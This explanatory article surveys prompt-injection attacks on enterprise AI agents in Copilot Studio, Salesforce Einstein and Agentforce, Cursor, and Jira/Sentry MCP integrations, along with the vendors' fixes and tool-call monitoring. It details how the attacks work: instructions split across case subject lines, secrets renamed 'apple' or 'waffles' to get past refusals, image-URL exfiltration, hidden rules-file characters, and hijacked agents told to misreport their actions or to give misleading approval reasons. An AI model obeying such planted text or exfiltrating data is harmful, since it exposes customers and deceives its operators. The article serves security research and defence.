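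At Black Hat, Sharbat blamed a gap in the usual defences. He said developers often filter the messages that reach an agent and the answers it gives, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". A filter on answers checks the text that a user is about to see, but this attack involved no user. The customer data went into a tool call, which the software carried out. A check on that call could have detected clear warning signs, because a customer service agent was about to send a list of accounts to an unknown outside address.

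### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft opened a case a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that its attack no longer worked. On 28 April, Microsoft paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. It rated the flaw critical, with information disclosure as the impact.

The fix was more than three months old when Sharbat showed the attack in Las Vegas. ATLAS labels the case an exercise and lists no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a published flaw. The entry is dated 1 June 2025, which matches neither the date of the report nor that of the fix.

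Microsoft didn't tell Zenity Labs what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a prompt-injection classifier that stopped the malicious emails before they reached the agent. The inference is reasonable, but an outsider can't always tell what blocked a message, and Microsoft may have made other changes.

If Zenity is right, the agent still had an open inbox and access to customer records, and could still email anyone. An attacker who found wording that the classifier missed would then be in the same position as Sharbat in February. Bargury told the Black Hat audience much the same, and Zenity Labs says prompt injection in Copilot Studio is still possible. But it did not publish a reworded email that got past the fix.

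Tony Redmond writes about Microsoft 365 for the people who run it. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, he admits he is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many overhype their findings to promote a company. He took this report seriously because Microsoft's security team had. He expected attackers to keep finding new exploits and Microsoft to keep fixing them.

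Redmond was especially worried about detection. Microsoft logs what people ask Copilot and what it answers, but an administrator would have to know what to look for in those logs. He compared finding the one entry in which an agent sends 500 customer records to Russia to finding a needle in a haystack. He thought that banning staff from building agents would be an overreaction, and suggested that companies limit building to a small group and review each agent before publication. Such a review could have caught the replica's unrestricted email tool, because checking an agent's settings is easier than searching a year of logs for a theft.

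### ShareLeak

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, published ShareLeak, an attack that closely resembled Zenity's. The attacker put the instructions in an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as the comments field, instead of in an email. When a Copilot Studio agent processed the form, it followed the instructions, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists, and emailed them to the attacker.

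CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Capsule found the data went out by email even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Zenity had warned of a different failure, expecting attackers to find wording that a classifier wouldn't recognise.

Microsoft had fixed ShareLeak by then, and customers did not have to do anything. This time it also published an official record, dated 22 January. *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and confirms that an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a victim. In an assessment added two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

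Capsule recommends stricter input checks and manual oversight, according to TechTarget's *News brief* (2026). Requiring an employee to approve each outgoing email could have stopped both ShareLeak and Zenity's attack if the employee read the emails carefully, but companies build these agents largely to avoid that work.

### Tenable's travel agent

In December 2025 the security company Tenable tested a different kind of attack on Copilot Studio, in which the attacker talks to the agent directly. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes the travel-booking agent that Tenable's researchers built for the test. Customers could use it to make a reservation, see a summary or change the details. The bookings were in a SharePoint file with invented names and credit card numbers, and the researchers gave the agent instructions restricting its behavior.

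The agent refused to answer when the researchers asked which tools it had. When they rephrased the request as if it were part of the agent's instructions, it listed every action it could perform. Sharbat had used the same kind of disguise at least ten months earlier, in the attack that Microsoft fixed in April.

The researchers had tried to limit each customer to one booking at a time. They gave the agent a tool called "get item", which retrieves a single record, and withheld "get items", which retrieves several. But the agent could use "get item" repeatedly. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, without disguising the request, the agent looked up all three and returned the customers' card details in one message.

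They also got a free holiday by using a prompt injection to make the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to update records so that customers could change their bookings, and that permission included the price.

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* gives only part of the explanation by attributing the weakness to how the agent interprets language rather than to the platform's code. The agent could return other customers' cards because nothing in the booking system checked whose reservation it was opening. Websites have long had the same flaw, which lets a visitor see someone else's order by changing a number in the web address. A database that released only the logged-in customer's bookings would have blocked the request however it was phrased.

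Tenable advises companies to move sensitive data into separate stores, give each agent only the access its purpose requires, restrict which fields it can change, and monitor prompts and actions. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems. Its test shows how badly a plausible agent can fail, but because Tenable designed both the agent and the attack, the test doesn't show how many real agents have the same permissions.

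### Checking each tool call

By 10 September 2025, Microsoft was letting all Copilot Studio customers add a check between the model and its tools, five weeks after Sharbat had complained that there was none. Before the agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio can send the proposed action to a separate security system, which allows or blocks it. Companies can use Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or their own software. Microsoft (2025) described Defender's version as a foundation for more advanced protections to come.

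According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio sends the security system the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, the tool the agent plans to call, the proposed inputs and the agent's stated reason for choosing that tool. In Zenity's attack, this would have included the attacker's address and the customer data the agent was about to send there. Classic agents, which don't use the orchestrator, skip the check. Agents that start on an incoming email go through it, because event triggers require the orchestrator.

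Microsoft's researchers described a very similar attack in their January 2026 post. In it, a finance agent processes every message sent to an invoice address, updates the CRM and confirms receipt to the sender. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's files for sensitive information and email back the results. Microsoft concedes that without safeguards the agent could treat this as a valid request. With the check on, Defender blocks the search, so the sensitive text never enters the agent's context.

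In another of Microsoft's examples, an employee plants instructions in a shared document. The agent reads a confidential file that the employee can't open, and Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents outside the company. In a third example, which covers the discovery stage, an attacker asks a public support chatbot what it can do. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

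Microsoft presents these as scenarios with expected results and gives no figures for how often Defender catches an attack or stops legitimate work. The software reliably stops any action that Defender blocks, but Defender first has to classify the action's intent and destination. It can get these wrong, so the protection is still a soft boundary. An email to a stranger is probably easier to classify correctly than Tenable's free holiday, where the agent used a permitted tool to change a field it was allowed to change.

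The security system has one second to respond. According to Microsoft, if no answer arrives in time, the agent continues as if the request had been approved. By default, agents also keep working if a company's security system breaks down. Administrators can change the setting for errors and late answers so that Copilot Studio blocks the request instead.

The check is also off by default. An administrator has to register an application, connect it to the security system and turn on data sharing for each environment or group of environments. Using Defender also requires coordination with other administrators. Some companies might leave the check off because they can't choose which data Copilot Studio shares and an outside provider may store that data in another region.

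For everyone else, Microsoft relies on its built-in protections. It calls custom agents "secure by default" and says that they block injected prompts as they run. Yet it acknowledged, when announcing the new check, that these protections may not be enough for organisations with advanced security needs. ShareLeak and Tenable's test suggest that even an ordinary company falls into that group if its agent reads messages from the public and can open customer records.

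From August 2025, Microsoft also let administrators stop builders from connecting tools under their own accounts, according to a Microsoft notice on the website of itelio, an IT company. The agent then has to ask each user to log in, and works with that user's access. This would help with an agent that employees talk to, since each of them could reach only their own data. It is hard to see how it would work for a customer service inbox, where nobody is present to log in. By default, Microsoft still lets builders use their own accounts.

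## Salesforce Einstein and the public support form

Zenity also attacked Einstein, the assistant that Salesforce builds into its CRM. In the Copilot Studio demonstration, a Microsoft agent had leaked customer records from Salesforce. This time the researchers changed records instead of stealing them. They submitted entries through a public support form, and when an employee later asked Einstein two ordinary questions, it replaced customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled.

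Einstein was a harder target than ChatGPT or the Copilot Studio agent. Salesforce had designed it to send the results of record searches straight to the screen without the model reading them, which should have made instructions hidden in those records useless.

### How a stranger creates a case

Companies use Salesforce for customer support as well as sales. It stores each support request as a case, a record with a subject line, a description and other fields. Customers can create cases themselves in two ways. With Email-to-Case, Salesforce turns each message sent to a company's support address into a case. With Web-to-Case, it creates a case whenever someone submits a form that the company has put on a web page.

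Either feature can let a stranger without an account write text into a company's CRM. In *Prompt Mines*, Zenity Labs blames companies that forget to put a login in front of their forms, hundreds of which it found with Google searches. A login would keep out most strangers, but it would also turn away prospective customers and people locked out of their accounts, whom many companies want to hear from. A search for open cases in the CRM can return a planted case along with the genuine ones.

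### Searches that the model didn't read

*Inside Salesforce Einstein*, by Zenity Labs, traces what happens to an employee's question. A supervising model passes it to one of several sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Salesforce calls the sub-agents topics and the tools actions. If the question is about open cases, the sub-agent uses an action named Query Records, which turns the question into a database query and runs it.

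Most agents would then have the model read the results and write an answer. In Einstein, ordinary software displayed the results as a list without a model reading them first. If a stranger had put an instruction in a case's subject line, it would have appeared in the list as text. This protection made Einstein less convenient for employees, who got a list of records when they might have preferred an answer.

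The protection applied to searches, but not to everything Einstein did with records. The Summarize Record action sent a record to a separate model, which read and summarized it. Zenity doesn't report an attack through that action.

Salesforce also surrounded Einstein with what it calls a trust layer, which limited Einstein to records the employee was allowed to see, masked personal details before they reached the model, and tried to block known prompt injections. According to Morgan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, one of its guardrails makes the model treat tool results as data, not instructions. The design Zenity describes is stronger because the model never receives the text and so can't mistake it for an instruction.

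Bargury thought well of Einstein's design. On 19 July 2025, almost three weeks before he published *Pwn the Enterprise*, he used it as an example of a hard boundary in an AI product. He wrote that an attacker could not inject instructions through CRM results. His team had already found a way to do so, and he added "Until someone finds a bypass" and promised more at Black Hat.

### Planting a prompt mine

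The researchers noticed that Einstein could answer follow-up questions about a list it had just displayed, so the software must have kept the search results in the conversation for the model to read. Salesforce had kept the model from reading the records only until the employee's next message.

Zenity calls its technique for exploiting this delay a prompt mine. The attacker plants an instruction in a record, and an employee's search brings that record into the conversation. The instruction takes effect only when the employee asks the question the attacker chose as the trigger. Zenity took the idea from Rehberger's work on delayed tool calls, in which injected text makes a model wait for a later message from the user before it acts. According to Zenity Labs, the planted instruction could still take effect five turns after the search.

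The researchers began with a harmless test. They created a case whose subject line gave the user's name as Tom, then asked Einstein for the open cases. When they next asked it for the user's name, Einstein answered "Tom".

Next, the researchers chose a common employee question about which customer accounts are available. Einstein would normally search the CRM for the answer. They planted a case that named two invented accounts and discouraged Einstein from using its tools. After a search had returned the case, Einstein gave the invented names without looking anything up. This was already a usable attack, because a salesperson could have acted on the false answer.

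To change records, the attacker needed longer instructions but had little room for them. Query Records returned only one field of free text, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters, or about 40 English words. The attacker could write as much as they liked in the description, but it would not reach the model. Zenity regards the limit as an accident of the platform, not a security measure.

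The researchers got around it by creating four cases and splitting the instructions between them. One case presented the others as a new company policy. Another redefined "the first case" as the task of changing every contact's email address, and had Einstein look up the contacts' ID numbers before starting. A third named the action that changes a contact and instructed Einstein to use it repeatedly. The last made Einstein carry out the task, rather than describe it, when someone asked about the first case. Brackets and other punctuation in the subject lines made it look as if the search results had ended and Einstein's own rules had begun. Zenity used a similar trick, a false document ending, against ChatGPT.

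An employee who saw these subject lines would probably have been suspicious, but Einstein displayed only the first three records from a search, while the model received every record. In Zenity's test, the planted cases were further down the list, so they influenced the model without being displayed.

### One session

Suppose a support worker asks Einstein for the open cases. Query Records finds the genuine cases and the four planted ones. The worker sees three genuine cases, but the software keeps the full results in the conversation.

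The worker then asks what the first case is about. The researchers chose this question as the trigger because people often ask it after seeing a list. The model reads the search results, including the planted subject lines, and treats the question as a request to update every contact. It calls Query Records again to get the contacts' ID numbers, then calls Update Customer Contact for each one in turn, entering the attacker's address.

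The attack not only hid an order in a record but also redefined "the first case." The employee had asked about the first case, so the model could connect the task to a real request from its user. Masking personal details probably wouldn't have helped either, because Einstein could make the changes with ID numbers alone.

Zenity Labs writes that the employee cannot stop the changes after asking the question. The attack is therefore zero-click in Bargury's looser sense.

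Zenity doesn't report how often the attack worked, and it depended on several conditions. The search had to return all four planted cases, which it might not do if the employee asked only for their own cases or one customer's. The planted cases also had to fall outside the first three results, and an attacker filling in a public form can't control how a company sorts its records. One of the planted subject lines refers to rules above it, so the order of the results may have mattered in other ways too. An attacker could try again by submitting more cases, but each attempt would leave more strange records for staff to find.

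Zenity says Einstein corrupted "all" the contact information, but Einstein worked with the employee's own access, so "all" can mean at most the contacts that employee could see. Zenity doesn't say how many contacts were in its test.

### How changed addresses let an attacker read the mail

In Zenity Labs' written account, Einstein gives every contact the same new address. That would disrupt a company's work, and any message sent to a customer from the CRM would go to the attacker. But customers would soon complain that they had stopped hearing from the company, and the attacker could not easily tell who each message was for.

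The version Bargury demonstrated was harder to notice. The Decoder reported that Einstein replaced each customer's email address with one at the attacker's domain, with the original address encoded before the @ sign. For example, anna@customer.example might become anna-customer@attacker.example. When the company wrote to Anna, the attacker's server would receive the message, keep a copy, decode her real address and forward the message there.

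This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly relays messages between two parties. Anna would still receive her mail and might not notice anything wrong. The attacker could read quotes, contracts and invoices, or change the bank details on an invoice before passing it on. To intercept her replies too, the attacker would have to route them through the same server, for instance by changing the reply address on the forwarded message.

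The attacker would see only mail that the company sent to the addresses in its CRM. An employee who wrote to Anna in an old email thread would still reach her directly. The attack would continue until someone noticed the new addresses and restored the old ones, even if the employee had closed the conversation with Einstein and Salesforce had fixed the flaw.

### The action a company had to add

Einstein could not change contacts by default. An administrator had to add an action that allowed this, so Bargury lists as vulnerable only Einstein users who had enabled an action from Salesforce's library. Zenity Labs thinks this is probably common, because an administrator can add the ready-made Update Customer Contact action with two clicks, but it doesn't estimate how many companies had done so. A company without such an action was safe from having its contacts' addresses rewritten, but its staff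 could still have received the false answer about available accounts.

When an administrator added an action to Einstein, it became available to every employee and ran on behalf of whoever was using Einstein. Zenity Labs had described this in an earlier post, *Over Permissions in Salesforce Einstein and Unexpected Consequences*, written about a week after Salesforce announced Agentforce, its platform for building customised agents. Even if a company wanted only its support team to edit contacts through Einstein, any employee with permission to edit contacts could have triggered the attack.

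The same post describes how an insider could change what an approved action does. Some actions run a flow, a series of automated steps that a company designs in Salesforce. Only administrators could connect a flow to Einstein, but other employees might have permission to edit it afterwards. Zenity's researchers logged in as one of these employees and added a step to a harmless flow that listed new accounts. When a colleague asked Einstein for new accounts, the flow still returned the list, but it also sent a customer a phishing email from the colleague's inbox. An administrator who had checked Einstein's list of actions might therefore not have known everything those actions could do.

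### The dispute over the fix

Zenity and Salesforce gave conflicting accounts of whether the attack still worked when Zenity presented it. In his newsletter of 8 August 2025, Bargury listed the Einstein flaw as "ticket closed" and said more than 90 days had passed. If he was counting from the day Zenity reported the flaw, Salesforce knew about it by early May.

*Pwn the Enterprise* also reproduces Salesforce's reply. The company's security team wrote that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on a fix. The team added that it didn't provide timelines and was closing the case. Zenity Labs called this response disappointing and wrote in *Prompt Mines* that "As of today, the attack still works."

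Salesforce gave the press a different account. According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, a spokesperson said the company had "fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025" and tested the fix, and that nobody could exploit the flaw any longer. The Decoder repeated the date.

Part of the conflict may be a misunderstanding. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity said vendors had marked every flaw as "won't fix" except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio. That doesn't fit the reply Bargury quoted, in which Salesforce promised a fix but gave no date. Salesforce may have closed the ticket, fixed the flaw in July and not told Zenity. That would explain the newsletter, but not the claim that the attack still worked.

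That claim depends on when Zenity last ran the attack, and Zenity Labs doesn't give the date. The post probably appeared after 19 July, when Bargury was still saving the bypass for Black Hat. If the researchers tried the attack again just before publishing, it worked after Salesforce's stated fix, but if they relied on a test from a draft written in June, both companies could be right. Bargury refers readers to the talk's slides for a timeline of the disclosure, but the dates of the companies' messages would not settle the question without the date of Zenity's last successful run and an account of what Salesforce changed.

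Salesforce has not given such an account. It was more cautious in its statement to Morgan than in the one it gave SecurityWeek. It described "layered, preventive controls designed to mitigate prompt injection risks", but gave no date and did not claim that the attack had stopped working. The phrase "fixed the specific issue" would fit either a complete fix or a narrow one. Salesforce could have removed search results from later turns of the conversation, which would stop all prompt mines of this kind, or it could have set a filter to recognise Zenity's four cases, in which case an attacker could try a fifth wording.

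### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, 17 days after the date Salesforce gave for its fix, the cybersecurity company Noma Security reported another attack that used a public form, this time to steal data from Agentforce. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and published it on 25 September.

The form belonged to Web-to-Lead, which works like Web-to-Case but creates leads, the records of potential customers. Its description field had a limit of 42,000 characters, according to Noma's account, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*. This gave the attacker much more room than Zenity's researchers had, so the attacker didn't need to split the instructions between several records.

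The attack began when an employee asked Agentforce about the planted lead. The agent read the lead's description and followed the instructions in it. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the instructions were a short list of questions, including a harmless one about mixing colours and one asking for the email addresses of the company's leads. The agent then had to end its answer with an image whose URL contained those email addresses. Zenity used the same method to get keys out of ChatGPT.

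Salesforce's pages defended against this route with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images and other material. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma therefore owned a trusted host, whereas Zenity had got past OpenAI's check on image addresses by becoming a customer of one. Ordinary software enforced Salesforce's list exactly as written, so the weakness was that the list had not been kept up to date.

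Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that ForcedLeak's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10. The Hacker News said every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead was affected. Salesforce Ben, a publication for Salesforce users, was more cautious, saying that these organisations might have been affected, particularly if their agents regularly processed leads from outside. The attack began only when an employee had the agent read the lead.

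Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and put its main protection in place on 8 September, six weeks after Noma reported the flaw, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches stop agents from sending their output to untrusted addresses.

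This blocks the theft however an attacker words the instructions, provided Salesforce keeps the list free of domains that others can buy. It would not have stopped the changes Zenity made inside the CRM.

The recommendations published with the disclosure included strict checks on form input and a filter for injected instructions. A company can reasonably question allowing 42,000 characters in a sales enquiry, but Zenity's four cases had already shown that an attack can fit within 255.

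### PipeLeak

In April 2026, Capsule Security published an attack on Agentforce called PipeLeak, alongside the ShareLeak attack on Copilot Studio. PipeLeak also began with text in a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review the lead, the agent retrieved records from the CRM and emailed them to the attacker. Capsule showed that a single form could make the agent send many leads, not only the one the employee asked about.

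After ForcedLeak, Salesforce introduced a protection that restricted web addresses, but PipeLeak sent the data out by email. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that Capsule, which sells protection for agents, published the finding on the day it announced its first funding. Salesforce responded with changes, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) lists patches from both Salesforce and Microsoft.

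Claw Times (2026) reports that Salesforce told the news site VentureBeat it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would now by default need a person's confirmation before taking actions by email. As with ShareLeak, confirmation helps only if the employee reads the emails carefully. The statement, as Claw Times relays it, covers only email, so it doesn't show whether an agent also needs confirmation before changing a customer's contact details.

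## Cursor reading Jira tickets

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A developer can ask the agent to explain code or fix a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer, which often holds the keys to a company's servers. According to *LLM Safety and Controls*, Cursor's guide for companies, "there is no security boundary between agents and your user account". The agent can read any file the developer can read.

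Jira is software for tracking work, with a ticket for each bug or request. A developer who connects Cursor to Jira through an MCP server can ask the agent to deal with a ticket without leaving the editor. Marina Simakov of Zenity showed that a malicious ticket could make the agent look for passwords and keys and send them to an attacker. She published the attack on 1 August 2025, five days before the Black Hat talk, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

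### From a support address to a developer's computer

An attacker can create a Jira ticket without a Jira account. Many companies handle customer support in Zendesk, a separate service, and automatically copy the requests into Jira so that developers see the bugs customers report. An attacker's email to the support address therefore becomes a Zendesk request and then a Jira ticket. When a developer asks Cursor for help with that ticket, the agent fetches it through the MCP server, and the attacker's text enters the agent's context.

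Simakov tested the last part of this path, what Cursor does with a ticket already in Jira. In a real company, a support worker might delete a strange request before any developer saw it, or the developer who received the ticket might not use Cursor.

The automatic version of the attack also needs auto-run, a Cursor setting that lets the agent act without asking the developer to approve each step. Zenity Labs says the setting is common because approving every tool call is exhausting, but gives no figures. Zenity Labs calls the attack 0click, although the developer has to ask about the ticket. The label therefore fits only Bargury's looser sense, and only if turning on auto-run doesn't count as an ill-advised step. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* advised against "Run Everything", the setting that allows every command.

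### Asking for an apple

In his first ticket, Simakov plainly asked for the API keys in the code repository. Cursor refused, writing in its displayed reasoning that it should not search for and expose sensitive data.

She then rewrote the ticket to ask for an "apple" instead of keys, and described the apple by the letters it started with. This time the agent found a JSON Web Token, a string that a program presents to prove that someone has logged in, and sent it out. Changing one term in the ticket got round the refusal, although the agent was handling the same kind of secret either way.

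In a version of the ticket that Willison describes, the attacker further disguised the instructions by encoding them as a string of letters and digits and presenting the string as an error value, which a developer would expect in a bug report. Cursor decoded the string without being asked. The attacker also instructed the agent to report only that it had fixed a timeout, so the developer would see a routine, believable answer. Willison writes that the attack worked "at least some of the time", and Zenity gives no success rate.

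### Credentials outside the repository

The second test went beyond the project's code. Simakov put dummy credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in her home directory, in the file where Amazon's tools normally keep them. An attacker with real credentials could do anything in the company's cloud account that the developer could.

She had turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, but it didn't stop the agent from reading the file. Cursor doesn't claim that it should. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the setting prevents the agent from "creating or modifying files outside of the workspace automatically". From the name, a developer could easily think that the agent couldn't read private files either. The setting's protection against changes is also limited. A reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about an agent that had deleted a user's Documents folder,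 explains that the setting restricts the agent's editing tools but not the commands the agent runs in the terminal.

Cursor rejected several of Simakov's attempts on security grounds. She succeeded with an encoded troubleshooting request that called the credentials "waffles" and described the folder and file by the first letters of their names. The agent searched her folders, found the credentials and prepared to send them to an outside website.

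Zenity Labs first writes that auto-run was on in this test, then that Simakov had turned it off "out of caution". It must have been off for the final step, because the agent stopped there and waited for her approval. The test therefore showed Cursor finding the credentials and preparing to steal them. With auto-run on, the agent would probably have completed the theft, as it had with the token. The approval step still gave a developer a chance to notice that a web address contained a set of credentials.

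### Two ways out

The agent could leak a secret by opening a web page whose address ended in the secret, much as ChatGPT had done by loading an image. The ticket described the page as a source of debugging information, so opening it looked like part of the developer's task.

The other way was to post the secret as a comment on the ticket, using the same MCP server that had supplied the instructions. An outsider usually can't read a company's Jira, but some companies link Zendesk and Jira in both directions. The comment could then reach the attacker as a reply to the original support request, even if the company blocked unknown websites.

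### Cursor's reply and the question of responsibility

Simakov reported the attack on 27 June 2025, and the Cursor team replied three days later. The team called the attack "a known issue" and said that MCP servers, especially those connected to untrusted data, present a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. It also recommended using .cursorignore, a file listing what the agent should not read. In the reply as Zenity Labs quotes it, the team did not promise a fix.

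This position is defensible. Cursor didn't connect Jira to Zendesk, and it can't detect which tickets began as a stranger's email. The customer chose that combination, and Willison had already argued that vendors cannot protect users from combinations that users create themselves. By default, Cursor also required approval before running a terminal command.

The advice is hard to follow, though. A developer who reviews the Jira server will find that it works as it should, because the danger is in the tickets. Another department that has never heard of Cursor may have set up the link to Zendesk. Willison objects that attackers have too many ways of getting text in front of a model for anyone to block them all. A company that followed the advice strictly would have to keep Cursor away from any Jira project that receives customers' bug reports, which developers need help with.

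Snyk Labs, which researches the security of AI systems, notes that the attack relied on tools built into Cursor, which weakens Cursor's case. Jira's server supplied the attacker's text and one way to send data out, but Cursor's own software read the files and could open the web page. Snyk's free scanner for risky combinations of tools would have missed the attack because it checked only the servers that users had installed, so Snyk extended it to cover the built-in tools. A company that links a public inbox to its developers' tickets is responsible for knowing that it has done so, while Cursor is responsible for what its agent can do after reading a ticket and for a setting whose name suggests a protection it doesn't give.

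As worded, the Cursor team's advice about .cursorignore applied to secrets stored in a repository, so it would not have covered the AWS file in the second test. Zenity Labs also recommends excluding sensitive files but calls this a best-effort control, and Cursor now warns in its guide that .cursorignore "is not a security boundary" because agents may find ways around it. For real protection, Cursor recommends encrypting sensitive data or using the operating system's file permissions. Permissions help only if they also block Cursor, since the agent normally runs with the developer's own access.

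### Nvidia's attacks on Cursor

Like Zenity, Lynch and Harang (2025) attacked Cursor at Black Hat that year. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, they put their instructions in the code itself. In one demonstration, they took an ordinary comment, a note for other programmers that the computer ignores, and added an order to begin every command with a harmless message from the red team.

They also used Cursor's rules files, where a project can set standing instructions for the agent, such as how to name things or lay out code. The file they made appeared to contain one sensible sentence about writing secure code. They had hidden instructions in the middle of it, using characters that the editor doesn't display, so a developer could read the whole file and approve it without seeing them.

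One set of hidden instructions made the agent add a marker to every file it edited, where an attacker might put malicious code. Another made it load an image from a chosen address at the start of each chat. A third had it attach the attacker's command to an innocent one and find an excuse to persuade the developer to allow both. In Simakov's second test, a person had to decide whether to approve the agent's last step. Lynch and Harang showed that a hijacked agent can give a misleading reason to approve. Cursor displays the full command before running it, so a careful developer could still notice the attacker's command.

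Two more of their demonstrations resemble the Jira attack, but instead of Cursor they used an agent that operates a computer by taking screenshots and moving the mouse. In one, the attacker posts a bug report on a public GitHub project. A developer asks the agent to help resolve the open reports, and the agent downloads and runs a program that gives the attacker remote control. In the other, the attacker proposes a change that adds a fake software package to the project, and the package runs the attacker's code when an agent installs it to test the change. Neither attack requires a company to have a linked support inbox, because anyone can post on a public project. Their slides contain no success rates.

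### Cato's test on Atlassian's server

Eight days before Simakov reported her attack, the security company Cato Networks published one that used Jira without Cursor. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) tested the MCP server that Atlassian, the maker of Jira, had recently announced. They combined it with Jira Service Management, Atlassian's own help desk product, so the attacker could submit a ticket directly through a support portal.

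In the test, a support engineer used an AI model connected to the server to process the ticket. The model followed the attacker's instructions and used the engineer's access to collect internal data and write it into the same ticket. The attacker had opened the ticket and could read the data there. This is the second of Simakov's two ways to get data out, and it worked without Zendesk.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack that they did not demonstrate. In it, a criminal breaks into the email account of a company's business partner and submits a request with hidden instructions. When a product manager uses AI to answer it, the agent comments on every open ticket with a link to a fake internal page that installs malware. Someone would still have to click the link, but it would come from a colleague's account in a system that staff trust.

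Cato recommends its own product, with a rule that blocks or flags any MCP tool call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking those calls would have stopped the theft in Cato's test, but it would also have stopped an agent from answering a ticket. It would not have stopped the web request, Simakov's other way of getting data out.

### Agentjacking

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security published an attack that can reach coding agents without a support inbox. It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. An app sends its reports with a key that can submit errors but not read them. The key sits in the website's public code because visitors' browsers have to use it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that anyone who copies the key can submit a fake error.

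Tenet's fake error included a section that looked like Sentry's advice for fixing the problem, with a command to run. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the command as part of the fix and ran it. The command downloaded a software package that Tenet controlled. Simakov's ticket had to make the agent search for a secret and then send it, whereas Tenet's error only had to make the agent run one command. The attacker's program could then look for AWS keys and passwords itself, without relying on a model that might refuse.

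The best-known figure from the study is a success rate of 85 percent. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests on Cursor and two rival agents, Claude Code and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* repeats it. Tenet's executive summary doesn't include the figure, and The Next Web doesn't report the number of trials, a separate result for Cursor, or whether the agents needed approval to run commands, which could change the rate a great deal. Tech Jacks Solutions noted that nobody outside Tenet had reproduced the figure. It is reasonable evidence that the attack often works under conditions Tenet chose, but it doesn't show how likely a company's own developers are to fall victim.

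Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a public Sentry key that accepted invented errors, which Sentry's design allows. The count doesn't establish how many of them had developers who read Sentry through an agent. Only 71 were among the million most popular websites, according to HEAL Security.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports the most telling result. Agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran Tenet's harmless test package. This shows that companies' actual configurations were vulnerable, which Simakov and Cato couldn't show because they had worked with their own set-ups. However, a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many agents read a fake error and ignored it.

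Some agents ran the command even after Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry's response resembled Cursor's. After Tenet reported the attack on 3 June, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's test, so an attacker would need to use different text. Sentry had a better reason than most vendors for not fixing the root cause, because a service that accepts errors from every visitor's browser can't require each visitor to log in.

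### What Cursor has changed

Cursor's developers have since moved away from relying on user approval. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, writes that people stop inspecting requests carefully as the requests accumulate, especially when running several agents at once. Lists of approved commands had also caused problems, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* states that even a seemingly harmless command, such as one that searches for files, could give the agent more power than the user intended.

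Version 2.0 introduced a sandbox on macOS, an environment restricted by the operating system in which the agent can run commands without asking. A command in the sandbox can change files in the project but not elsewhere, can't open files listed in .cursorignore, and can't use the internet unless the user allows it. Cursor had extended the sandbox to Linux and Windows by February 2026. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than others, and that a third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox.

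This is a hard boundary that would block a terminal command from sending out a key, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped Simakov. A sandboxed command can still read files outside the project, including the AWS credentials unless the user has excluded them. The sandbox also covers only terminal commands. According to a June version of Cursor's documentation archived by Tech Dev Notes (2026), it doesn't cover calls to MCP servers or requests for web pages, the two routes Simakov used to get data out.

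When users allow sandboxed commands some internet access, Cursor by default permits a list of sites that includes GitHub and storage services run by Google and Cloudflare, where anyone can open an account. Zenity had used a reputable host of this kind to get past OpenAI's image check. There is no report in these sources of a theft from Cursor by that route. A company can replace the default list with its own.

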